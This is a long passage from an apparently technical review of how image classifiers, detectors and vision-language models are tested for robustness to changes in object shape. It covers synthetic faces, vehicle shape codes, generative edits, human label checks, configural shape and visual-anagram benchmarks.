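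The number of picture pairs the search renders is also unclear. If the 49 unsuccessful runs each used all 200 rounds, they account for 9,800 of the 12,587 iterations, and the successful runs took about 55 rounds each. So an iteration seems to be one round, which involves K pairs of pictures, but the paper gives no value for K. If K were 4, the search would find failures in 0.1% of rendered pairs, the same rate as uniform sampling.

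Average accuracy on single draws is the wrong measure for a search that gets 200 attempts. Engstrom and colleagues used a better one for rotations and shifts, the worst result from k random settings. If each draw independently has a 99.9% chance of a correct answer, all 200 draws are correct 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. The policy search's 49% is well below that. For Gaussian draws, the same calculation gives about 25%, 45%, 1% and 67% for the four networks in order, so Gaussian sampling would beat the policy search on three of them. These estimates are rough because each is based on only 2 to 23 failures.

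The best evidence that the policy helps is its comparison with random optimisation, which searches by trying random changes. Accuracy was 34% to 58% under the policy and 73% to 96% under random optimisation, although the paper does not state how many attempts each random optimisation run had.

### How much of the failure is due to shape?

Both tests varied shape and texture together, and the second also varied head angle, so the drop from 99.9% to 49% cannot be attributed to shape. Three separate searches, each varying only one of these groups of parameters, would have shown how much each group contributes on its own, but Ruiz and colleagues do not report any.

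Their description of the failing faces suggests all three groups matter. Recurring features include a long nose or a tucked-in jaw, very pale or dark skin, and differences between the left and right sides. According to the paper's supplement, failing faces had many different values of the first two shape weights, which roughly control the height and width of the face, but rarely had average values of the third and fourth. Raising the third weight makes part of the head protrude, and raising the fourth tucks in the jaw. Both changes are hard to see from the front and obvious in profile, which would make the two pictures harder to match.

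This explanation is plausible, but a feature visible from only one side wouldn't help a person match the pictures either. Nobody showed the failing pairs to people, so most people may also see two different individuals in some of the 51 failures.

More extreme faces were not always harder for the networks. According to the supplement, most unsuccessful runs got stuck at the edges of the allowed range, on faces that were difficult but still correctly matched.

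### A weakness planted in advance

Failures on rendered faces might not occur on real ones. To test whether synthetic faces can expose a weakness that comes from real training data, Ruiz and colleagues deliberately created such a weakness. They trained one network on about 491,000 photographs of real people. For a second network, they removed the photographs in which the head turned more than 45 degrees to one side (the negative side), and for a third, they removed those in which it turned more than 45 degrees to the other (the positive side). Both reduced training sets still contained at least 440,000 photographs.

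They then rendered 25 synthetic people, each once from the front and once at a range of angles, and measured how similar each network judged the two pictures to be. The table shows how far each deprived network's similarity fell below that of the fully trained one:

| Photographs removed from training | Full profile, negative side | Frontal | Full profile, positive side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
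| Positive side | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Each network did worst on the side missing from its training, so the synthetic faces revealed the planted weakness. The result is clearer for the third network than for the second, which also lost 0.10 on the side its training had included. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the general losses to about 10% less training data, but the third network had lost nearly as much data and did almost as well as the fully trained network on the side it had seen. A tester who did not know about the missing photographs might have concluded that the second network was weak on profiles in general.

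The check covers head angle only. Ruiz and colleagues chose it because software can estimate it from real photographs and because a given angle means the same thing in a rendering as in a photograph. With dozens of shape and texture weights, they point out, it is almost impossible to find a real person close to a given synthetic one. They also do not report how the three networks performed on real photographs at the missing angles. So the experiment shows that gaps in real training data can surface on synthetic faces, but not that a face shape found by the search would cause trouble in a photograph. (A mathematical bound linking simulated and real error comes up in a later section.)

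### Regions of failure

Ruiz and colleagues suspected that failures usually form connected regions, rather than isolated points that disappear when any parameter changes slightly. They mapped these regions with a flood fill, the method that paint programs use to colour an enclosed area. The program lays a grid over the parameters around a known failure and lists the neighbouring grid points. It takes a point from the list, renders the face and tests it. If the network fails there too, the program adds the point to the region and its untested neighbours to the list. The region is complete when the list is empty.

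Each grid point has four neighbours when there are two parameters and 124 when there are 62, as in the main test. A region ten grid steps wide in each of the 62 directions would contain 10⁶² points, so Ruiz and colleagues mapped only the first shape weight and the first texture weight, comparing a frontal face with a profile whose jaw was open. Of the four networks, only the first in the accuracy table had a failure region in this plane. MobileNet, one of the other three, stayed far above its threshold throughout.

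The existence of a failing region is not very surprising, because a network's similarity score changes almost continuously with the weights. A face clearly below the threshold must therefore have failing neighbours if the grid is fine enough. The region's size in standard deviations would be more useful, since it would show how many people might fall inside, but the paper does not report it. A plane with no failures also does not show that a network is robust, because 58 other shape and texture weights remain fixed. The search found failures for all four networks once those weights could vary.

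### Learned shape codes for vehicles

*SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to vehicles, using a neural network in place of a mean shape and linear directions of variation. Each vehicle is described by a code z of 256 numbers. A network g(z, x), trained on 3D models of cars, gives roughly the signed distance from a point x to the vehicle's surface, which is negative inside, positive outside and zero on the surface. The search follows gradients through a detector to change the code, with a penalty on ‖z − z₀‖² that keeps it near the original code z₀. The detectors work on laser scans from self-driving cars, so the results don't directly measure the robustness of image classifiers.

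The experiment includes a control that the face study lacks. For each altered vehicle, Chen and colleagues made another by moving the code the same distance in a random direction. They scored detection as the share of vehicles found, averaged over confidence thresholds from 0 to 1. For a coupé, the score was 0.755 originally, 0.716 after a random change and 0.466 after the search. The other four vehicles followed the same pattern. Since both changes cover the same distance, the larger loss after the search must come from the direction of the change.

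Distances in this code have no unit comparable to a standard deviation among real cars. To connect the results with real vehicles, Chen and colleagues found the closest match for each altered shape among 8,000 vehicles from driving records. The detector gave these matches lower scores than the original five models, although some matches looked quite different from the altered shapes. A random selection from the same 8,000 would have been a useful comparison, because ordinary vehicles reconstructed from partial scans might also score lower than the five clean models.

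### Recent tests with synthetic faces

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) supplies the human judgements missing from the 2021 work. The researchers compared six networks with the same design but different training, using faces from the Basel model and from an image generator. Some face pairs were random, and the researchers optimised others so that the networks would give conflicting estimates of how different the two faces looked. Then 864 people ranked the pairs by how different the faces looked to them.

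On random frontal faces from the Basel model, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's rankings. On the optimised pairs, two of the six did significantly worse than the other four. Both were trained only on Basel faces, one to identify people and the other to compress and reconstruct pictures. The gap between the best networks and the agreement among people also widened. A search can reveal differences between networks that random testing misses, as it did for the four networks with nearly equal scores on real photographs. The task is different, though, because ranking pairs by similarity does not show whether someone would mistake one person for two.

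Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested whether face recognition models rank in the same order on synthetic faces as on real ones. They compared 24 models on 12 synthetic and seven real datasets, without searching for failures. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The two best synthetic datasets had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real ones, about as high as the correlation among the real datasets, and the worst averaged −0.52.

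The worst set, ControlFace10k, was designed for evaluation and has a frontal view and two profiles of each synthetic person, much like the pairs in the 2021 search. Its main fault is that the networks score different people as too similar. A test with only same-person pairs cannot reveal this fault, so Ruiz and colleagues' ranking of their four networks, with MobileNet the most robust, needs to be checked separately against real photographs.

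## Editing shape with generative models, and checking the label

Meshes and face models give a tester exact control over geometry, but the images look like computer graphics. A generative model, a network trained to produce images that resemble photographs, can show a reshaped object in a realistic scene. But the tester loses direct control over the geometry and can be less certain that the object still matches its label.

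### Changing a generator's internal values

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images realistic. Each layer of the generator passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Early layers tend to determine the objects and their layout, and later layers tend to determine edges, materials and colours.

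Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, used this division of labour to test ImageNet classifiers. They took BigGAN, a generator that draws pictures of a requested class, and changed each activation a to

a + pσ,

where σ is the activation's usual spread and p is a number that the search adjusts. With p = 0.5, an activation with a spread of 2 moves by 1, and one with a spread of 0.1 moves by 0.05.

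For each picture they drew a wrong target label at random. The search followed gradients back through the classifier and the generator to reduce the gap between the highest score and the target's score. They limited the Euclidean norm of all the p values together. This limit started at 1 and grew by 3% plus 0.1 after every step until the classifier gave the target label. After 100 steps the limit is about 80. The size of the change when a search succeeds is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that would have worked.

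One person who did not know the study's purpose checked the pictures. If they judged that the unaltered picture showed the intended class, they saw the altered one beside it and chose whether it showed that class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. Dunn and colleagues discarded every pair in which either picture failed, such as a Komodo dragon altered so that the classifier labelled it an "overskirt". The check is fairly lenient because a person who can see the original, and the class name among the answers, may accept a picture that they would not have recognised on its own.

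For all four classifiers, the search succeeded on more than 80% of the pictures. The average size of a successful change depended heavily on the layers:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pixel attacks (Euclidean norm) | 57.9 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
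| ResNet-50, trained on pixel attacks (maximum norm) | 55.5 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Only sizes in the same column are comparable. Training on pixel attacks made ResNet-50 much harder to fool with changes to the last layers, but much easier to fool with changes to the first layers. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training makes a network ignore fine texture and depend more on large-scale features, which can be just as unreliable. The two pixel-trained networks are also far less accurate on ordinary photographs. Their lower accuracy might explain some of their weakness to early-layer changes, but not their resistance to late-layer ones. On handwritten digits, pixel training made almost no difference to robustness against coarse changes.

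Restricting the search to early layers shifts the changes towards shape and layout but isolates neither, so the early-layer column does not measure robustness to shape alone. When the search could alter every layer, it turned a backpack into a "remote control" by reshaping the outline and recolouring a button and seam. A mountain tent became a "Norwich terrier" after the mountains flattened and a dog-shaped rock appeared. It is also impossible to say what a change of size 89 does to a tent, and Dunn and colleagues note that changes of equal size can look very different in strength.

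### Moving and shrinking objects in photographs

Recent studies mostly edit existing images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image step by step. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to test segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of the whole image.

For a geometry edit, their program cuts out an object and moves the pixel at (u, v) to

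(e₁u + b₁, e₂v + b₂),

where e₁ and e₂ set the scale and b₁ and b₂ the position. A diffusion model then paints background into the area that the object has left. The same formula moves the correct pixel labels, so nobody has to draw them again. If e₁ and e₂ differ, the object's proportions change, but Yin and colleagues report the results only as changes of size and position. In the strict sense, then, this is mostly not a test of shape. It does show how a tester can keep explicit coordinates for the object and leave only the background to a generative model.

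Yin and colleagues scored 13 models by intersection over union, the number of pixels that the model and the correct labels both assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If an object covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100, of which 80 are right, the score is 80/120, or 67%. On photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, the average score fell from 72.8% to 69.7% when objects shrank by the more harmful of the two reported settings, and to 69.5% when they moved further. On COCO, which has many more classes, it fell from 23.6% to 20.1% with the change in size and 21.6% with the change in position.

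On Pascal, changing an object's material lowered the score much more, from 83.2% to 60.0%. On COCO, shrinking the object had the larger effect, removing 15% of the score, while changing its material removed 11%. Whether these models are more sensitive to surface than to geometry therefore depends on the photographs.

Models that accept any class name as text scored higher than older models on pictures with edited geometry, but they lost at least as large a share of their original score, despite having stronger components and more training data. On COCO, when objects moved furthest, SEEM fell from 27.4% to 24.9%, a larger relative drop than that of the older DeepLabV3+, which fell from 22.1% to 20.8%.

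Some of the loss may come from the editing. For changes of colour and material, Yin and colleagues also passed photographs through the diffusion model without requesting any change, which lowered the score by about one point. For size and position, they report only the original photographs as a baseline. They could have controlled for editing here by repainting the border of an object without moving it. The one training method that helped, CutMix, pastes rectangles from one training photograph into another. With CutMix, one model kept 98% of its score instead of 94%, perhaps partly because it had been trained on images with pasted edges.

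### Signs with the wrong shape

A stop sign is normally an octagon. A vision-language model that sees a diamond-shaped one can report the shape in the picture or the shape that stop signs usually have. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested which it does. (They are a different group from the designers of the Fourier outlines.)

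Google's Gemini generated pictures of six kinds of traffic sign, each with its usual shape, and was then told to change the shape but keep the text, colours and markings. The tested models had to choose between circle, triangle, rectangle, pentagon, octagon and diamond. In a second condition, the prompt also contained 16 example pictures with correct answers, which could make it clearer that the question was about the picture. The scores below combine ordinary and edited signs.

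| Accuracy on sign shapes (%) | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 94.2 | 99.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 93.7 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 87.5 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 83.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.3 | 98.9 |

Without examples, all five models named the shapes of plain coloured figures with 98.3% to 100% accuracy. For Qwen3-VL 32B, adding examples raised accuracy by 12.3 points on edited signs and left it unchanged on ordinary ones, where it was already about 96%. These results imply that without examples the model named the shape of about 85% of the edited signs correctly, assuming four edited signs for every ordinary one, a ratio that fits the averages. The study's own count of 120 of each would give about 79%. So the model usually named the actual shape, but it made more mistakes when the sign had an unusual shape.

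To find the cause, Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the model's image representation that encoded the sign's identity. Accuracy without examples rose from 86.4% to 92.6%, whereas blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 79.2%. This is good evidence that recognising the sign interferes with reporting its shape. Not every wrong answer was necessarily the sign's typical shape, however, and some errors may be ordinary confusions, such as between a diamond and a rectangle.

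### What the editor changes besides the shape

Before using the edited pictures, two annotators answered the same multiple-choice questions without knowing the intended answer. A picture passed only if both chose that answer and both approved its quality. Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to four other kinds of edit:

| Requested change | Candidates | Accepted | Share accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
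| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2 |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9 |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6 |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 38.5 |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4 |

The choice of object probably explains much of the 90% success rate for shape edits. A sign is a flat plate, and each target shape has a common name. Adding or removing a leg also changes an object's geometry, and nearly two thirds of those edits failed. We can't tell from the 90% rate whether an editor asked to lengthen a horse's neck would do as well as it did with signs or as badly as it did with legs.

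The failures are consistent with image generators' tendency to drift back towards familiar objects and layouts, as Wang and colleagues point out, though the rejected pictures also include blurred and ambiguous ones. Rejecting these pictures protects the labels, but it also limits the test to unusual objects that the editor was able to draw.

Even a successful edit gives the tester less control over shape than a coordinate does. Setting the Fourier coefficient c_{-2} to 0.2 produces the same rounded triangle every time. An instruction to make a sign diamond-shaped doesn't specify the diamond's width or angles, so two edited pictures can contain different diamonds. A tester cannot halve such an edit, place it on a grid or report the amount of change at which a classifier fails without measuring the finished picture.

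Edits also alter features that nobody asked to change. In Yin and colleagues' comparisons, several existing editors disturbed the background when they changed an object's colour or material. Their own method can turn an object brown when asked to make it wooden, because wooden objects in the training pictures are often brown. It also loses detail in faces, so they removed pictures of people and animals facing the camera. If an edit meant to change shape also changes colour, a classifier's failure on the edited picture cannot count as a failure on shape.

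### Keeping the old answer when the object has changed

Unlike in most tests so far, the correct answer in the sign test changes with the edit, and a model errs by keeping its old one. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show that networks make this error, being too invariant to changes that matter for the task, as well as the more familiar one of being too sensitive to changes that do not. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the class content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations.

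Let O(x) be the label that people give to x, with K(x) again the classifier's answer. Starting from an image x that the classifier labels correctly, a changed version x* reveals

- excessive sensitivity if K(x*) ≠ K(x) but O(x*) = O(x);
- excessive invariance if K(x*) = K(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x).

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add that people must still be able to name x*, which rules out scrambled pictures. They also require x* to lie within a fixed distance of x, because otherwise any 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered 8.

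A classifier that labels every picture "mug" is perfectly stable but wrong about every bowl. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use a constant classifier like this to argue that robustness tests must measure both kinds of error as well as accuracy. They then looked for excessive invariance in trained networks. Given a handwritten 8, for example, their program rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training digits of other classes until it finds one, perhaps a 3, that nearly coincides with the 8. It then changes only the groups of pixels that turn the 8 into a 3. The program's edits changed 26 of 784 pixels on average, and they count as changes of shape because they add, remove or move strokes.

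A panel of 40 people labelled 100 altered digits, and a label counted as agreed if at least 70% of those who saw the digit chose it. The panel agreed on a new label for 48 digits, agreed on the old label for 34, and did not agree on the other 18. On the digits whose label had changed, an ordinary network matched the panel's answers 54% of the time, while a network designed to withstand changes to a small number of pixels matched them 38% of the time.

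Tramèr and colleagues found the clearest case in a network mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of test digits, as long as no pixel value changed by more than 0.4. Within that limit, people gave a new label to 37% of the digits altered by an automated method and 88% of those edited by hand. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated digits and 12% of the manual ones. Its guarantee covered changes that turned one digit into another, for which keeping the original label is an error.

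A shape test can check for both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance by varying one parameter. Suppose people call an object a mug until it reaches 1.4 times its original width, disagree between 1.4 and 1.8 times, and call it a bowl beyond that. A classifier that stops answering "mug" at 1.2 is too sensitive, and one that still answers "mug" at 2.0 is too invariant. Between 1.4 and 1.8, neither answer is treated as an error. The test requires people's answers across the whole range, including widths at which the classifier seems to behave well.

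### People and networks under graded distortion

Van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, tested people and networks on images distorted by a whirl effect, which twists the picture around its centre, at settings of 50%, 150% and 250%. Sixty-five people learned to recognise seven kinds of primate from 105 photographs in a 15-minute online session. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet were fine-tuned on the same photographs. Van Dyck and Gruber excluded two people with very low scores from the analysis.

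| Accuracy (%) | People (median) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 85.7 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Whirl 50% | 81.0 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Whirl 150% | 76.2 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| Whirl 250% | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 |

Each condition had 21 pictures, so each picture accounts for 4.8 percentage points of accuracy. At the mildest setting, GoogLeNet got one fewer picture right than the typical person. At the strongest, ResNet-50 got six right and the typical person got 13. Guessing would give three. The networks' accuracy fell much further than people's did, and the gap is too large to be explained by one or two unusual photographs.

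People also failed on eight of 21 pictures at the strongest setting, so a network's error there may be on a picture that nobody could reasonably be expected to name. Reporting the networks' accuracy only on pictures that most people still recognised would fix this. The evidence for a decline from one setting to the next is weaker than the evidence for the difference between people and networks, because each photograph was tested at only one strength and some may have been harder than others. All three networks are old, so the result is little evidence of how current models would do.

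The choice of available labels also affected the results. Without further training, and with all thousand ImageNet labels available, the networks often classified a whirled primate as a "snail" or a "coil", which is wrong about the animal but describes the distortion fairly well.

### Panels, similarity scores and model judges

Human judgement defines whether a change preserves the label, but a panel's verdict depends on the tester's method. Jacobsen and colleagues counted 48 changed digits under their 70% rule and 55 when they accepted the most common answer. Everyone also labelled 98 of 100 unaltered digits correctly, so the disagreements about altered digits came from the alterations. Van Dyck and Gruber's participants also made mistakes on undistorted pictures, and some of their later errors must reflect unfamiliarity with primates.

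Asking people to choose among several names without seeing the original is a stricter check than asking whether an altered picture still shows a backpack. Two people guessing at random among the six sign shapes would both pick the intended one only once in 36 attempts on average. But requiring agreement also removes borderline pictures, which a tester would need in order to find where people switch from one name to another. Labelling by a panel is also slow and expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made one set of altered digits for all their networks instead of attacking each network separately and paying for new labels every time.

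Checking the label with a similarity score takes less work. A program can measure the distance between the original and edited pictures, or between their features in a network such as CLIP, and accept the edit if the distance is small. Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether the label still holds. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a change that removed the ball from a photograph of a tennis ball had a smaller Euclidean norm (23.2) than a nearly invisible change to the same photograph (24.3).

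Better features help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Any score without this property will sometimes accept an edit that changes the label or reject one that preserves it. Naturalness ratings, like those GPT-4o gave in the wrinkle study, do not check the label.

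A second model used as the judge may fail on the same pictures as the model under test. Wang and colleagues report results for Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3-VL 32B on the same edited pictures, across all five tasks and without examples. Both models were right on 51.7% of the pictures, only Gemma on 15.4%, only Qwen on 9.2% and neither on 23.7%. If Gemma had acted as the judge and rejected every picture on which its answer differed from the intended one, it would have removed 61% of Qwen's errors and raised Qwen's accuracy from 61% to 77%, even though both human annotators had approved every rejected picture.

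Yin and colleagues' automatic filter carries a similar risk. It first discards whole pictures with low CLIP scores. It then runs a separate segmentation model and measures the loss at each pixel, which rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The filter ignores any pixel whose loss is more than twice, or less than half, the model's average loss for that class on real photographs. If the average is 0.3, the filter keeps only pixels where the model gives the correct label a probability between 55% and 86%, so every pixel that the model misclassifies is excluded from the test. Some of those pixels are faulty edits, but others may be correct edits that the tested models also misclassify. Yin and colleagues also selected pictures by hand, which catches bad edits but cannot restore pixels that the filter has removed.

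Model judges can still save work by sorting candidates for people to review. To confirm excessive sensitivity, reviewers need to look only at pictures on which the classifier changed its answer, as Dunn and colleagues' labeller did. Excessive invariance occurs in pictures on which the answer stayed the same, so a tester who sends only apparent failures for review will miss it.

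## Local parts and overall arrangement

A classifier may keep its old answer after an important change because it recognises an object's parts but not their arrangement, which psychologists call configural shape. Such a classifier would still answer "bicycle" if an editor put the saddle underneath the pedals. It could also make errors under ordinary deformation, because when a bend makes every part look slightly unfamiliar, it could not rely on how the parts fit together, as a person can.

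### Coordinate and relational changes

One example is a figure made of lines one pixel thick. A horizontal bar 20 pixels long extends right from the middle of a tall vertical post, and a stroke 8 pixels tall stands on the bar's free end. In words, the bar joins the side of the post, and the stroke is above the bar.

A coordinate change moves a part but leaves this description true. For instance, the bar and stroke could slide 5 pixels down the post together. A relational change makes the description false, as when the stroke hangs below the bar instead of standing on it. In these examples, the coordinate change alters more pixels (48) than the relational change (16).

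People show the opposite pattern. Bowers et al. (2022), who review differences between neural networks and human vision, describe five experiments by Hummel and Stankiewicz with figures of this kind. Participants learned a set of figures and then saw altered versions. They often mistook a figure with a coordinate change for the original, but rarely mistook one with a relational change for it.

In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) tested whether convolutional networks trained to classify large sets of objects are, like people, especially sensitive to changes in the relations between an object's parts. With precisely controlled deformations, the number of relational changes best predicted people's responses, whereas the networks were equally sensitive to every change. The researchers then trained the networks on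 images in which only relations identified the correct class, but this did not make them more sensitive to relations in general. They conclude that learning to classify objects is not enough to produce human shape perception. They suggest that people treat an image as a view of a real object, and a changed relation as a change to that object.

This is good evidence about convolutional networks trained with labels, but it does not rule out that they can make some use of arrangement. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) reports that their reliance on arrangement varied widely. Networks relied strongly on the spatial relations between features for a collection of sketches and some ImageNet classes, but only on local features for a collection of animals and other ImageNet classes. The study found no sign, however, that the networks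 combined these relations into the global shape of an object.

Networks may fail to apply the relations they learn to new figures. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, networks learned to judge which polygons had more sides when they had three to five sides, but performed at chance when they had six to ten. People learned the relation from a few examples and easily applied it to new figures.

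In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) compared coordinate and relational changes in 15 networks, including six transformers. They measured the cosine similarity between a network's activations for the original figure and for each altered version. If a network responded as people do, the coordinate version would be much closer to the original. Instead, the two similarities largely overlapped across layers. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the relational version was closer, as the pixel counts would suggest. Their main text reports only the layer with the largest effect, but they warn against this practice because even tiny differences become statistically significant with so many pictures and layers.

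### Split silhouettes

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested how networks respond to the arrangement of parts, using animal silhouettes, which networks can often name. They took 40 silhouettes from each of nine ImageNet classes, cut each one across the middle and mirrored one half, so that a bear's head might face left while its feet point right. In one version, the two halves look like separate objects that touch. In the other, which they call a "Frankenstein", the halves line up to form a single object.

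Both versions made recognition much harder for people. The networks performed about as well on Frankensteins as on whole silhouettes, and attempts to train them to use global shape failed. According to Bowers et al., the earlier study *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* similarly found that rearranging a silhouette's parts harmed the networks less than making its outline jagged, while people showed the opposite pattern.

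York University's *Study even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) presents Baker and Elder's result as evidence that networks take potentially dangerous shortcuts. The experiment is better evidence of shortcuts than of danger. "Bear" is arguably the best of the nine available answers for a Frankenstein bear. A network that gives this answer would be excessively invariant only if people gave the picture a different name, and here people merely became less accurate. The test therefore shows that people and networks use different cues, but not that the networks' answers are wrong.

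Mirroring half of a symmetrical outline, such as a turtle seen from above, leaves the picture unchanged. Silhouettes can also hide subtle differences in arrangement because they have no internal detail.

### The visual-anagram test

A rearranged picture makes a clearer test if it has a new correct label. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, for example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

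A diffusion model generates both pictures together. At each step, it estimates the noise in the current canvas as if the picture should become a wolf. The program also shuffles the canvas into the second order, and the model estimates the noise as if that picture should become an elephant. The program returns the second estimate to the original order, adds the two estimates and uses the sum to remove some noise. (The printed formula gives both estimates the same text prompt, presumably by mistake.) After the last step, the program cuts the canvas into a 4-by-4 grid. The two pictures differ only in the order of the pieces.

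The configural shape score is

pairs with both pictures named correctly ÷ all pairs.

There are nine possible animals, so a network guessing at random would name both pictures correctly with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same answer. It could still name up to half of all the pictures correctly.

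Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs. Two groups of transformers scored highest: the DINOv2 models, which learn from pictures without labels, and the SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. For comparison, people saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score. The table includes three BagNets, which can use only small windows of the picture.

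| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96 | 56 | 77.78 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 44 | 61.11 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.35 | 17 | 23.61 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 61.28 | 4 | 5.5 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 55.08 | 1 | 1.38 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 41.38 | 2 | 2.78 |

The SigLIP model and the ViT-B/16 trained with labels have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their configural shape scores differ by 54 percentage points. With 72 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 10 points, so the choice of pairs is very unlikely to explain the gap. ImageNet accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts.

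The two models also differ in how they produce an answer. The ViT-B/16 scores each of the thousand ImageNet classes, and the program takes the highest score among the classes that belong to each animal. SigLIP compares the picture with a text prompt for each category. This difference cannot explain all the high scores, because DINOv2 reached 61.11% and the largest EVA-CLIP model reached 77.78%, both with an ImageNet classifier attached.

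Style is harder to rule out as a cause. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. A model trained on a wider range of pictures may recognise painted animals more easily, regardless of how it uses the arrangement of their parts. Testing all the networks on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals would show how much style matters.

A network might also use clues at the seams between pieces rather than the overall arrangement. The BagNets' low scores are evidence against this, at least for features up to 33 pixels wide. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide, and a face could extend across two or three of them. A high score therefore shows that a network combines information from different pieces, though not necessarily from the whole animal.

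### Blocking attention between patches

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the stage at which a network combines distant parts. A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and passes them through a series of blocks. In each block, a mechanism called attention updates each patch with information from the others. DINOv2-B/14 uses a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, much smaller than a piece of the anagram.

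The researchers restricted attention in one block at a time. Each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, in the "attend inside" condition, and only to patches further away in the "attend outside" condition. The class token, which gathers information for the final answer, could still attend to every patch.

Limiting attention to nearby patches in a middle block sharply reduced DINOv2's configural shape score. The same restriction in early or late blocks reduced it less. Blocking attention to nearby patches had little or no effect in any block. The ViT-B/16 trained with labels depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did. These results suggest that DINOv2 first processes patches fairly locally, then revises its representations of them in the middle blocks based on the rest of the image.

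Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient for a high score. The evidence that it is necessary is stronger. Away from the border, only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. "Attend inside" therefore excludes 243 patches and "attend outside" excludes 13, so the second restriction might do little harm even if distance did not matter. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to only 13 distant patches, chosen at random. The number of excluded patches does not explain why the middle blocks matter most, because it is the same in every block.

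A second analysis compared the activations for different pairs of pictures. In a large EVA-CLIP model, the early layers gave similar activations to pictures with the same pieces. By the final layers, the activations for two wolves made of different pieces were more similar than those for a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, which had a configural shape score of 16.67%, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar activations in every layer.

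### Shape bias and configural shape

The standard test of whether a network relies on shape or texture uses pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is

shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

When a picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, people choose the shape about 95% of the time, whereas ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture 70% to 80% of the time. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it can rise without any improvement in shape recognition. Suppose a network shown 100 such pictures gives 30 shape answers and 60 texture answers, a shape bias of 33%. If further training reduces the texture answers to 10 and leaves the shape answers at 30, the bias rises to 75%.

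Doshi and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures with artificially varied textures, networks trained on pixel attacks, and networks that pass on only the outputs of their most active units. All three methods substantially raised shape bias, corrected for accuracy, but barely raised the configural shape score, if at all. A network can therefore become less dependent on texture, or more robust to pixel attacks, and remain poor at using the arrangement of parts.

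Removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test pictures, and leaving it only inside the object, raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on varied textures does on the original pictures. The measure of shape bias therefore also depends on texture outside the object.

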